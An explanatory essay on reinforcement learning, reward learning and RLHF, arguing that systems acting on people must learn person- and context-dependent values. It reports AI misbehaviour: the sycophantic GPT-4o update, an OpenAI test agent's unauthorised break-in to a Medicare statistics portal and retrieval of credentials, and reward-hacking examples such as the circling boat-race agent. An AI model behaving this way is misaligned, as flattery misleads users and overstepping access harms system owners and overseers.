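# Reinforcement learning that affects people: why it must learn values that depend on person and situation

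## Reinforcement learning, rewards and human values

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists gaming, robotics, online advertising, public health and language processing among the fields where it has succeeded.

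In a game, the score supplies the reward, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. When a system acts on people, for example by sending health messages or giving advice, somebody has to decide how much reward each action should get. People disagree about that, and the same person may judge an action right in one situation and wrong in another. So it is unclear where the reward should come from, or whether a single reward could serve everybody.

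### The loop of state, action and reward

At each decision time, the agent (the system under training) observes the state, which is the set of variables that describe the current situation. It then picks an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. Gazi and colleagues illustrate this with phone apps that support a patient's health, some of which have already run in clinical trials. The state includes readings such as heart rate and reported stress, the action is to send a notification or stay silent, and the reward might be a biological measurement that should increase. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training changes the policy but normally doesn't change how rewards are assigned.

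The agent maximises a total over time, usually $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Gazi and colleagues put the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten decisions and a factor of 0.5 only two. For a patient, the choice of factor is already a judgement about how much next month matters, though engineers may set it for statistical reasons. A smaller factor makes learning from scarce data more stable, but it also pushes the agent towards short-term results. The agent also has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. This does little harm in a simulator, but a run of badly timed messages to a real patient may end with the patient deleting the app.

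The reward is the only part of this loop that defines good and bad. If a medication reminder app earned a point for every tap on a button marked "taken", training would favour whatever produces taps, whether or not the person took the pill. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that lets another merge from a slip road. The car earns +1 when an action reduces the difference in speed between them and loses 1 when an action increases it. This reward omits the distance between the cars, which also matters for a safe merge, so the designer has to keep adding terms and adjusting them against each other. People who want these systems to behave ethically therefore mostly start with the reward. Of the works that Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) classified in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, 22 alter the reward function and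 8 alter the policy function.

All this assumes the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither affirms nor refutes this, but works out which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot express goals under which two outcomes can't be ranked, or goals whose parts share no common scale. This matters a good deal for moral values, because someone who thinks that no gain in health could ever be weighed against a breach of confidence has a goal of roughly that kind.

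### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Reward learning replaces the hand-written reward with one inferred from human behaviour. Its older form, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for finding one.

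A common version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$, so only the weights have to be found. For a driver, the features might be speed and distance to the next car. In the best-known success that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers used 24 features and inferred an expert helicopter operator's weights from recorded flights. They then trained a real remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres.

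Rewards are hard to infer from behaviour because many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally optimal. In a less trivial case, a nurse who always telephones her patients in the evening may be protecting their privacy, since they are at home by then, or she may have found that they answer more often.

One widely used remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adds a rule for choosing among the candidates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as finding a probability distribution over courses of action that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. In this distribution, the probability of a course of action is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. The rule selects an answer but adds no evidence about the nurse's reasons.

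How much the ambiguity matters depends on the use. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. That seems good enough for copying a skill. But when the aim is to learn what somebody values and act on it in situations they never demonstrated, two rewards that agree on every recorded evening call may recommend opposite actions on a Sunday morning.

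### Learning the reward from choices

Demonstrations also require a person who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviours that people can recognise but cannot perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to estimate the reward from their answers. The agent trained on the current estimate while contractors compared more of its clips and the network adjusted the estimate to fit their answers. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for complex tasks, and teaching novel behaviours such as the backflip took about an hour of human time.

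To get from choices to numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give option $x$ a score $r(x)$ and option $y$ a score $r(y)$. The probability that a person picks $x$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1 the difference is 1, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Training runs the formula backwards: it looks for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. (It is also the exponential rule of the maximum-entropy method, cut down to two options.)

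The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 0.73. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 2 learned from one patient's choices does not necessarily mean the same as a 2 learned from another's. The plain formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap between scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

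The contractors could also call the clips equally good, which the method recorded as an even split, or say they could not compare them, in which case the method dropped the pair from the data. Dropping the pair is a sensible way to handle a bad question about clips of a robot. But with moral choices, "I cannot rank these" may be the person's actual view, and the learned reward would not reflect it.

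Researchers can combine human demonstrations with human preferences. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people first demonstrate a video game, then compare clips of the agent's play while it trains.

Chatbot developers adopted the pairwise method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy is the language model, and the action is its answer to a user's prompt. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers collect prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one the judge preferred. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, which scores any answer to a prompt. Then they train the language model to raise that score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. In the version that *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement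 Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes, the language model receives the score only after it completes the answer.

Direct preference optimisation, a variant that the same paper covers, keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. The judge can also be another model. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, counts such feedback under the same name. The standard recipe always scores an answer from the prompt and the answer alone. It includes no information about the person who chose between the answers, so everybody's choices go into one reward.

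### Preference, value, norm and context

An invented case will help to keep the terms apart. A reinforcement learning agent on a patient's phone has to decide what to do when a dose of medicine falls due. Option A shows a reminder with the name of the medicine on the screen. Option B shows a neutral prompt, and option C sends nothing. Two values are at stake, and each option serves them to a different degree:

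| Option | Health | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A: names the medicine on the screen | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B: neutral prompt | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: sends nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The scores, which run from 0 to 1, are also invented. They reflect simple guesses that a named medicine is the hardest to mix up but anyone nearby can read it, and that a neutral prompt still suggests there is something to hide.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, for instance B over A. A value is a standard people use to judge options, and it can explain the ranking. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition of values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour" and distinguish the grounding of a value from a value system. The grounding measures how far each option serves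 the value in a particular domain, as the columns of the table do. A value system describes how much weight a person gives to each value, so two patients can accept every number in the table and still want different reminders.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider a choice between two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2 (higher is better). A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets $2(-1.8)-2.0=-5.6$ for the city and $2(-2.1)-1.2=-5.4$ for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency has more weight. They warn that such results depend on the units. Halving the sustainability scores, for example, changes the totals to −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, so the driver takes the city route instead. A statement like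 "health matters twice as much to her as privacy" therefore means little unless the scales for health and privacy are specified.

A norm is a shared rule about what people may, must or must not do in a given role or setting. For example, a nurse must not call out a patient's diagnosis across a waiting room, even if the patient would not mind. Privacy may be the reason for this norm, but the norm is about conduct and applies however much weight anyone gives to privacy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not represent norms explicitly. In their model, a forbidden action leads to one outcome if someone detects and punishes it and to another if nobody does. This seems inadequate for the nurse's case because it treats the rule only as a risk of getting caught.

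Context means the features of a situation that change which option a person judges right. Gazi and colleagues note that the word has a narrower technical use in the branch of reinforcement learning that deals with one-off decisions, where "context" means the state, or what the system observes. The system may not observe every feature that affects the person's judgment. For example, a phone might detect that its owner is on a bus but be unable to detect that her employer is in the next seat.

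Context can change the weights, as when a patient cares more about privacy at work than at home. It can also change the grounding. In an empty room, option A exposes nothing, so its privacy score of 0.0 is wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that grounding can depend on context, since fairness may mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of work in another. But they assume one agreed grounding within a domain and let only the weights differ, by person.

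### Variation between people and within one person

Suppose two patients sit on the same bus at the same hour, and one wants option A while the other wants B. These are heterogeneous preferences: the situation is the same and the people differ. Now suppose a single patient wants A at home and B on the bus. Here the person is the same and the situation differs. In symbols, the worth of option $x$ to person $i$ in context $c$ is

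$$u_i(x,c) = \sum_k w_{i,k}(c)\, g_k(x,c),$$

where $g_k$ is the grounding of value $k$ and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight that the person gives it. Variation between people comes from changing $i$ while $c$ stays put, and variation within a person from changing $c$ while $i$ stays put. Weights can drift over the years too; Gazi and colleagues mention preferences that evolve from one deployment of a system to the next.

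A system would have to learn different things in the two cases. For the two patients on the bus, it needs to know which of them is using the phone, and a profile filled in once might be enough. A profile doesn't help with the single patient, because no fixed pair of weights makes her want A at home and B on the bus unless the scores of the options also change. The system needs to know where she is, and it needs several choices from her in different places, since one choice from each of a thousand patients would not separate variation between people from variation between situations.

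If the data don't record where a person made each choice, her choices can look like indecision. Suppose she picks A five times at home and B five times on the bus. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those ten choices alone gives A and B equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance of her picking A in either place, even though she had a clear preference in each.

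## What deployed systems have done to people

A click on a thumbs-up button gives even less information than those ten choices. It shows that somebody liked an answer when they read it, but not why or whether it did them any good the next day. In April 2025 OpenAI added such clicks to the reward for training ChatGPT, and it withdrew the resulting model within days.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

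OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rates a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The rating combines several signals: whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

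In late April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update changed several things, including memory and the freshness of the data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI calls this sycophancy. Its tentative explanation is that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

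An invented example shows how this can happen while the primary signal itself stays the same. A user writes at midnight that he wants to resign in the morning. A cautious answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected clicks, and a cheering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the clicks have a weight of $w$, the totals are

$$0.8 + 0.4w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 + 0.9w.$$

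The two scores are equal at $w = 0.6$. At a weight of 0.5, the cautious answer scores higher, 1.00 to 0.95, and at 0.7 it scores lower, 1.08 to 1.13. So a modest change in one weight can reverse the advice.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users reacted to the new model. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company gave the evaluations and A/B test more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update.

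The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. When a test uses the same measure as the reward, a good result shows that the training worked but is no evidence that the reward was sensible.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Neither of the company's accounts estimates how many people acted on bad advice, so the episode is much better evidence of what the model did than of what happened to its users.

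The clicks were somewhat informative. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and the people in the A/B test did like the new model. But the reward gave too much weight to being liked, the testing had the same flaw, and the people in charge then set aside the one warning they had. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might catch advice that people come to regret, but not advice that leaves the user content and somebody else worse off.

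### Why a health app cannot experiment freely

Researchers who run health apps usually know what outcome they want, such as lower blood pressure, but they can't measure it in the minutes after the app sends a message. They also can't let the system learn by trying everything. Gazi and colleagues contrast such apps with an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. That agent learned entirely in a simulator, and its policy stayed fixed once it raced people. No simulator of a patient is that accurate, so a health app has to learn partly from the patient, at the risk that she stops using it.

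There is also very little data on each person to learn from. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. They expected two to four decisions per person per week, or 16 to 32 in the eight weeks before the algorithm's first update. Five yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 32 ways, so one patient would supply about one observation per combination at best. The system needs at least two to compare sending a message with sending nothing.

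Designers work around this by pooling data, so the messages a new patient receives depend at first on how other patients reacted. Gazi and colleagues warn that pooling can bias decisions towards the population average. This bias matters most for people who are far from the average, who also most need the system to adapt.

Designers also test algorithms on simulated patients. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a "digital twin" from the records of earlier deployments and then varying it, for example by making people respond less to messages or by removing some of the data. An algorithm that fails in these simulations never reaches a patient. But the twin can only reproduce reactions that somebody recorded, so it can't show that a message embarrasses people if researchers in earlier trials didn't ask about embarrassment.

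Once a clinical trial starts, its researchers often cannot change the algorithm without invalidating the results. If they discover in the third week that the reward is poor, the algorithm may have to keep using it on the patients in that trial, unless the problem is serious enough to stop the study.

### HeartSteps, Oralytics and LowSalt4Life 2

HeartSteps uses a phone app and an activity tracker to encourage people to move. Its researchers have deployed it four times, first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then twice with people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and most recently with adults with obesity in the Southwest. Five times a day, a reinforcement learning algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the algorithm takes into account the person's physical activity and how many suggestions she has already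 received.

A separate component sends messages to people who have been sitting for too long. To limit the burden, the researchers decided in advance that it should send an average of 1.5 messages a day. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, explain why this limit is hard to keep. The day is divided into three four-hour blocks, and the system should send an average of half a message per block. Every five minutes it checks whether the person has taken fewer than 150 steps in the last 40 minutes. If it were known in advance that 20 of the 48 checks in a block would meet this condition, the system could send a message at each of those 20 with a probability of $0.5/20 = 0.025$. That number isn't known at the start of the block, so the system has to adjust the probability during the block.

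In data from 82 people, Meng and colleagues found that the method kept to the limit on average but not for each person. For example, two people who get 0.5 and 2.5 messages a day average 1.5, but the second is interrupted five times as often. The data contain 10,137 messages over 9,423 days, or about 1.1 a day, which is below the target, although on some days people gave the system few chances to send one. Participants had some protection because they could set times when the app was not to disturb them.

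This evaluation covers the method that rations the messages, and it shows that researchers can set a limit on burden outside the reward and roughly keep to it with real people. The learning algorithm wasn't evaluated here, so this isn't evidence that it made anybody healthier.

HeartSteps had a gap in oversight from 15 February to 9 April 2020, when a server error kept step counts from reaching the system. Under the trial's rules, people without recent step data could not be sent messages, so participants should have received no messages about sitting during those eight weeks. The failure was relatively mild because the system was designed to send nothing when it lacked data.

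The LowSalt4Life 2 trial aims to get people with high blood pressure to eat less salt. Half the participants get an app, and the other half get the app plus notifications when their phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant. For the first two months, the second group receives a notification on 80% of arrivals. The researchers then divide this group again, and for one part of it a learning algorithm determines whether to send a notification on each arrival. The algorithm uses the time of day and week, the weather, a rough label for the situation such as "shopping" or "social", and whether the person has opened the app in the past week.

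The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses each action based only on its immediate reward. It draws a random estimate of each option's reward from a range of plausible values and picks the option with the higher estimate. If the data so far suggest a 70% chance that sending a notification is better than not sending one, it sends one about 70% of the time. The trial caps that probability at 95% so that the algorithm never stops experimenting entirely.

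The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. Gonzalez and colleagues care about whether she chooses food with less salt, but no sensor detects that. They decided against asking her each time because it would burden her, leave many gaps and produce unreliable answers. Opening the app is a reasonable substitute early on, since she might use it to look up low-salt dishes. Later it can be misleading, because someone who has learned to choose well no longer needs the app. The algorithm then gets no reward for her success and may send her fewer reminders than she needs. The researchers expected this and accepted it, partly because people tire of notifications.

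The substitute can also fail in the other direction: a person may open the app, glance at it and order the salty dish.

The reward also includes no penalty for interrupting people, so a notification that raises the chance of an opening from 20% to 21% counts as worth sending. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that later trials could subtract a penalty for each message, as in a design framework that Trella and colleagues illustrated with Oralytics. With a penalty of 0.05, for example, the algorithm would send a notification only if it raised the chance by more than five percentage points. Somebody would still have to choose the penalty, and one that suits one patient may be far too low for another.

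Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, linked to an electric toothbrush. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt based on recent brushing, the date and time, and recent app use. Brushing is closer to the goal of preventing dental disease than opening an app is, and the toothbrush records it automatically, so patients don't have to report it.

There is less evidence that these trials benefited people than that they were carefully designed. Gazi and colleagues think reinforcement learning has shown promise in recent clinical trials of such apps. For LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues report simulations comparing their algorithm with a simpler one on 100 artificial data sets. The simpler one did better when context did not affect how people responded to notifications, and clearly worse when context had a large effect. This supports letting the algorithm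 use context, but the simulations still measured success by whether people opened the app and did not model what they ate.

The LowSalt4Life 2 team oversaw the algorithm well. They checked every update against a second run on their own computers, and compared how often the system sent notifications with how often it should have. Through these checks they found a fault in data collection, which they repaired within days. The trial's weak point is its reward, as the researchers themselves describe.

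ADAPT, a planned successor to this work, does more to account for burden. In this trial, 75 people will use the system for 36 weeks. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm they designed for it in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*. The reward is a weekly measure of how people feel about being active. The algorithm makes 12 decisions for each weekly score, so it must infer which ones helped. Liu and colleagues model two effects of a suggestion. It may make exercise more appealing that week, and it may also make the app seem less useful, which would make the person feel worse about exercise in later weeks. The basic reward therefore counts irritation against a message only to the extent that it eventually lowers the score.

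### Calls to mothers in India

Health workers can't telephone every patient, so a call to one can mean no call for another, unlike the messages in the trials above. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, runs a maternal-health programme in which a bandit algorithm chooses which mothers get a call. Meng and colleagues cite field studies by Mate and colleagues (2022) and Verma and colleagues (2023) as real uses of this method to keep people from losing touch with a health programme, but do not discuss the results.

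The aim is to keep more women in the programme with the same number of calls. The reward determines who goes without one. In an invented example, one call is available for three mothers. The first has a 90% chance of staying engaged without the call and 95% with it. For the second the chances are 40% and 70%, and for the third 10% and 15%. The call would raise their chances by 5, 30 and 5 percentage points, so an algorithm that maximises engagement calls the second mother. The third is the most likely to drop out, but she gets no call because it would probably not keep her in the programme.

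This follows from choosing engagement as the reward, and it can happen even when testing and oversight work properly. If the third mother also has the most dangerous pregnancy, the reward does not reflect that unless the designers include it. Taking turns would eventually reach her, but the programme would lose more women overall, and people who run such programmes can reasonably disagree about which approach is better.

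### The Medicare statistics portal

Patients and ChatGPT users at least know that they are dealing with a system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Staff at the government agency had no dealings with the agent and did not notice that it had got in.

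The agent's task was harmless. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) says it was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It ran commands, copied internal files and statistics, and wrote files of its own.

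OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, but it changed its account of whether the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its first e-mail to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes, the company reported no evidence of such access. In its later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It also described less serious activity at three other Australian public bodies.

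The known facts don't establish that a reward for correct answers taught the agent to break in, though the reward may have contributed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation". It describes the model as experimental and internal, without the full safeguards of the company's public products, and says that research tasks of this kind train a model to find and analyse public information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company said the breaches happened during evaluation, and an evaluation need not change a model.

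The failure of oversight is much clearer. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, during a review of billions of past runs. The company began that review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the message to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later.

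The Australian side had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed it might have gone undiscovered without the company's e-mail. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

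OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon credited this monitoring with a faster warning about another case, which reached the government of New South Wales within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time when AI systems misbehave or break into computers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Such a rule would shorten delays like the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail, but shortening the eight weeks before the discovery would require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

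## Whether good engineering is enough without moral values

Real-time monitoring and mandatory reporting are engineering and legal measures, and neither teaches an agent that breaking into a server is wrong. If these measures are enough, developers can leave moral questions to courts and parliaments and concentrate on building reliable machines.

There are four reasons, some stronger than others, to think that systems that act on people also need to respect moral values.

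### People who never chose the system

A patient can delete a reminder app they installed, but a job applicant can't choose which program screens their CV and may not know that a program is screening it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, monitoring, performance evaluation, task allocation and dismissal among the workplace uses of AI that EU law treats as high-risk. In each case, the employer chooses a system whose results affect staff or applicants.

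Customer satisfaction can't be the only standard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. A developer who never asks this question has in effect chosen to consider only the user.

But pedestrians don't choose the lorries on their street either. Speed limits, driving tests and liability protect them, and nobody thinks a lorry has to care about pedestrians. When people can't choose whether a machine affects them, somebody must represent their interests, but that doesn't settle whether it should be a regulator, the developer or something inside the machine.

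### What a reward leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out that a robotic vacuum cleaner could clean a room in many unacceptable ways, such as breaking a vase or harming a cat. If the reward counts only dust and time, breaking the vase carries no penalty, and the robot will learn to knock it over if that saves two seconds.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that designers can't write down everything people care about, so an agent optimises a proxy instead. Even if the proxy is almost right, the result that scores best on it could be disastrous by the true standard. He cites an agent that was trained on the score of a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points, never finishing the race.

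Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase and another for harming the cat. This works in a warehouse, where they know what the robot will meet, but much less well in strangers' homes. Learned values might not do better. If nobody compares two clips with a cat in them, the learned reward may cover cats no better than the hand-written one did. Gabriel similarly objects that people's behaviour reveals only the choices they face in real life, so it is a poor guide to emergencies, which are rare and morally important. Any reward can leave out something that matters, which is a reason to distrust it even when it is learned from people.

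### Trying things on people

An agent that learns by trial and error is experimenting on the people it deals with. This hardly matters when the agent sends a notification about salt, as in LowSalt4Life 2, but it might matter when the agent advises someone on whether to resign.

Medicine has long dealt with this problem by asking patients for consent, having a committee review each trial, and stopping trials that go badly. The EU's AI Act borrows part of that approach. *Article 61* requires developers to get freely given and informed consent from the people on whom they test a system in real-world conditions (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Article 60* makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test (Mishcon de Reya).

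Consent addresses much of the worry when it comes from the only person affected, but it does less to protect bystanders. The rule also concerns tests done before release, while a system may keep experimenting with its users afterward.

This reason is a problem for anyone who wants machines to learn morality by trial and error, because an agent learning that way would have to humiliate some people to find out what humiliates them. It is a better argument for having people set limits before the agent starts, which a cautious engineer would recommend anyway.

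### One judgement, repeated everywhere

A clinician with poor judgement about privacy embarrasses her own patients, but a flawed policy makes the same bad choice on every phone that runs it whenever the system observes the same situation.

Suppose the only three employers hiring for a type of job each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only one suitable applicant in a thousand. If they share a screening system that makes the same mistakes each time, all three reject the same one in ten, and those applicants have no other employer to try.

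Uniformity has advantages too. A uniform system treats like cases alike, as people expect officials to do, and its developer can correct a mistake everywhere at once. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of ChatGPT, and nobody could retrain thousands of human advisers that quickly. Most people also accept the maximum dose printed on a packet of painkillers, which applies one judgement to a whole population.

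The objection is much stronger when reasonable people disagree about the judgement, because whoever sets the policy then settles for everybody a question that used to get many different answers. Of the four reasons, this one counts most directly against a single fixed reward, since even a carefully written one would impose the same answer on everyone. But several competing suppliers or a menu of settings would also restore some variety, so it doesn't follow that the system must learn anybody's values.

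### What a system could align with

"Respecting moral values" could mean several things, and Gabriel distinguishes six goals for a system. These goals can lead a phone assistant to respond differently when a man tells it to stop his elderly mother's calls while he is at work.

An assistant that follows the man's *instructions* blocks every call, including the one his mother makes from the kitchen floor after a fall. An assistant that follows his *expressed intentions* works out that he meant only the chatty calls and lets the urgent one through. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing this gap between instructions and intentions. But intentions can be misinformed or malicious. If the man wants to isolate his mother until she signs over her house, an assistant that follows his intentions helps him do it.

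*Revealed preferences* are those that his behaviour shows. He declines nine of her calls in ten, so the assistant blocks more of them. Gabriel objects that people prefer things that harm them, for example when they are addicted. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them spiteful. And preferences adapt to hardship. If the assistant studied the mother's choices, it might find that she asks for very little because she has got used to nobody coming.

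*Informed preferences* are what the man would want if he were rational and knew the facts. If he cares about her, he would then want to take the call after the fall. If he doesn't, knowing the facts wouldn't change his mind. *Interests* are what is objectively good for him, such as health and friendship, and an undisturbed afternoon might serve them. The assistant could count her interests too, but then it needs a rule for weighing them against his.

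The last goal is *values*, which means the assistant does what morality requires by the standards of a particular person or society. Gabriel favours this goal, partly because it can combine the others. For example, the man directs his assistant, but within limits that protect his mother. Gabriel compares this with Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

The definition is hard to put into practice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises it as vague and proposes defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Researchers can at least ask people about these criteria. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

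Gabriel also separates the technical part of alignment, how to get values into a system, from the normative part, what those values should be. Progress on the technical part doesn't settle the normative one. Even with inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a good person's conduct, somebody must choose the good person, or decide whether a large set of data should include the behaviour of fanatics. Developers can't settle this by counting what most people do, since most people could be mistaken. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator, a case in which this question hardly comes up.

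The engineering and the choice of values also affect each other. Gabriel doubts that developers can perfect the engineering first and add whatever values they like later. A reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward, which suits moral theories that judge acts by their results, such as utilitarianism. It suits theories based on rights much less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would raise the total.

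### What works for other dangerous machines

Hospitals let some patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button connected to a pump. The pump delivers a small dose, and then the button does nothing for several minutes. Too much morphine can stop a person's breathing, but the pump contains no representation of that fact or of the patient's welfare. People accept it without having to teach it ethics because its task is narrow, its doses are limited, nurses check on the patient, a doctor can change the settings, and a regulator can order a faulty model off the market.

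Much of this applies to reinforcement learning. The HeartSteps researchers limited the number of messages separately from the reward, and their system sent nothing when it lacked data. The Medicare breach also looks like a failure of ordinary precautions, especially monitoring. Smart and colleagues report that several safety researchers believe such harms come from basic design choices, and that preventing them requires examining both a system's objective and how people and institutions use it.

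Supporters of this view can also argue that a claim about a machine's values is harder to check than a limit on what it does. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method makes the models value-aligned. They also say that nobody has independently evaluated the method. A buyer would at least know how to test a claim about how often the system invents documents.

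Research on machine ethics gives some support to the view that good engineering is enough. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work on reinforcement learning agents meant to behave ethically and found that many of the experiments used abstract worlds with forbidden areas. They often had difficulty telling these experiments from ordinary work on safe reinforcement learning. If staying out of a forbidden area is enough to make an agent ethical, then ordinary safety engineering has been producing ethical agents for a long time.

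### Constrained reinforcement learning

Engineers can build a limit into the training itself. In constrained reinforcement learning the agent receives two numbers after each action, a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the designer sets a limit $d$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

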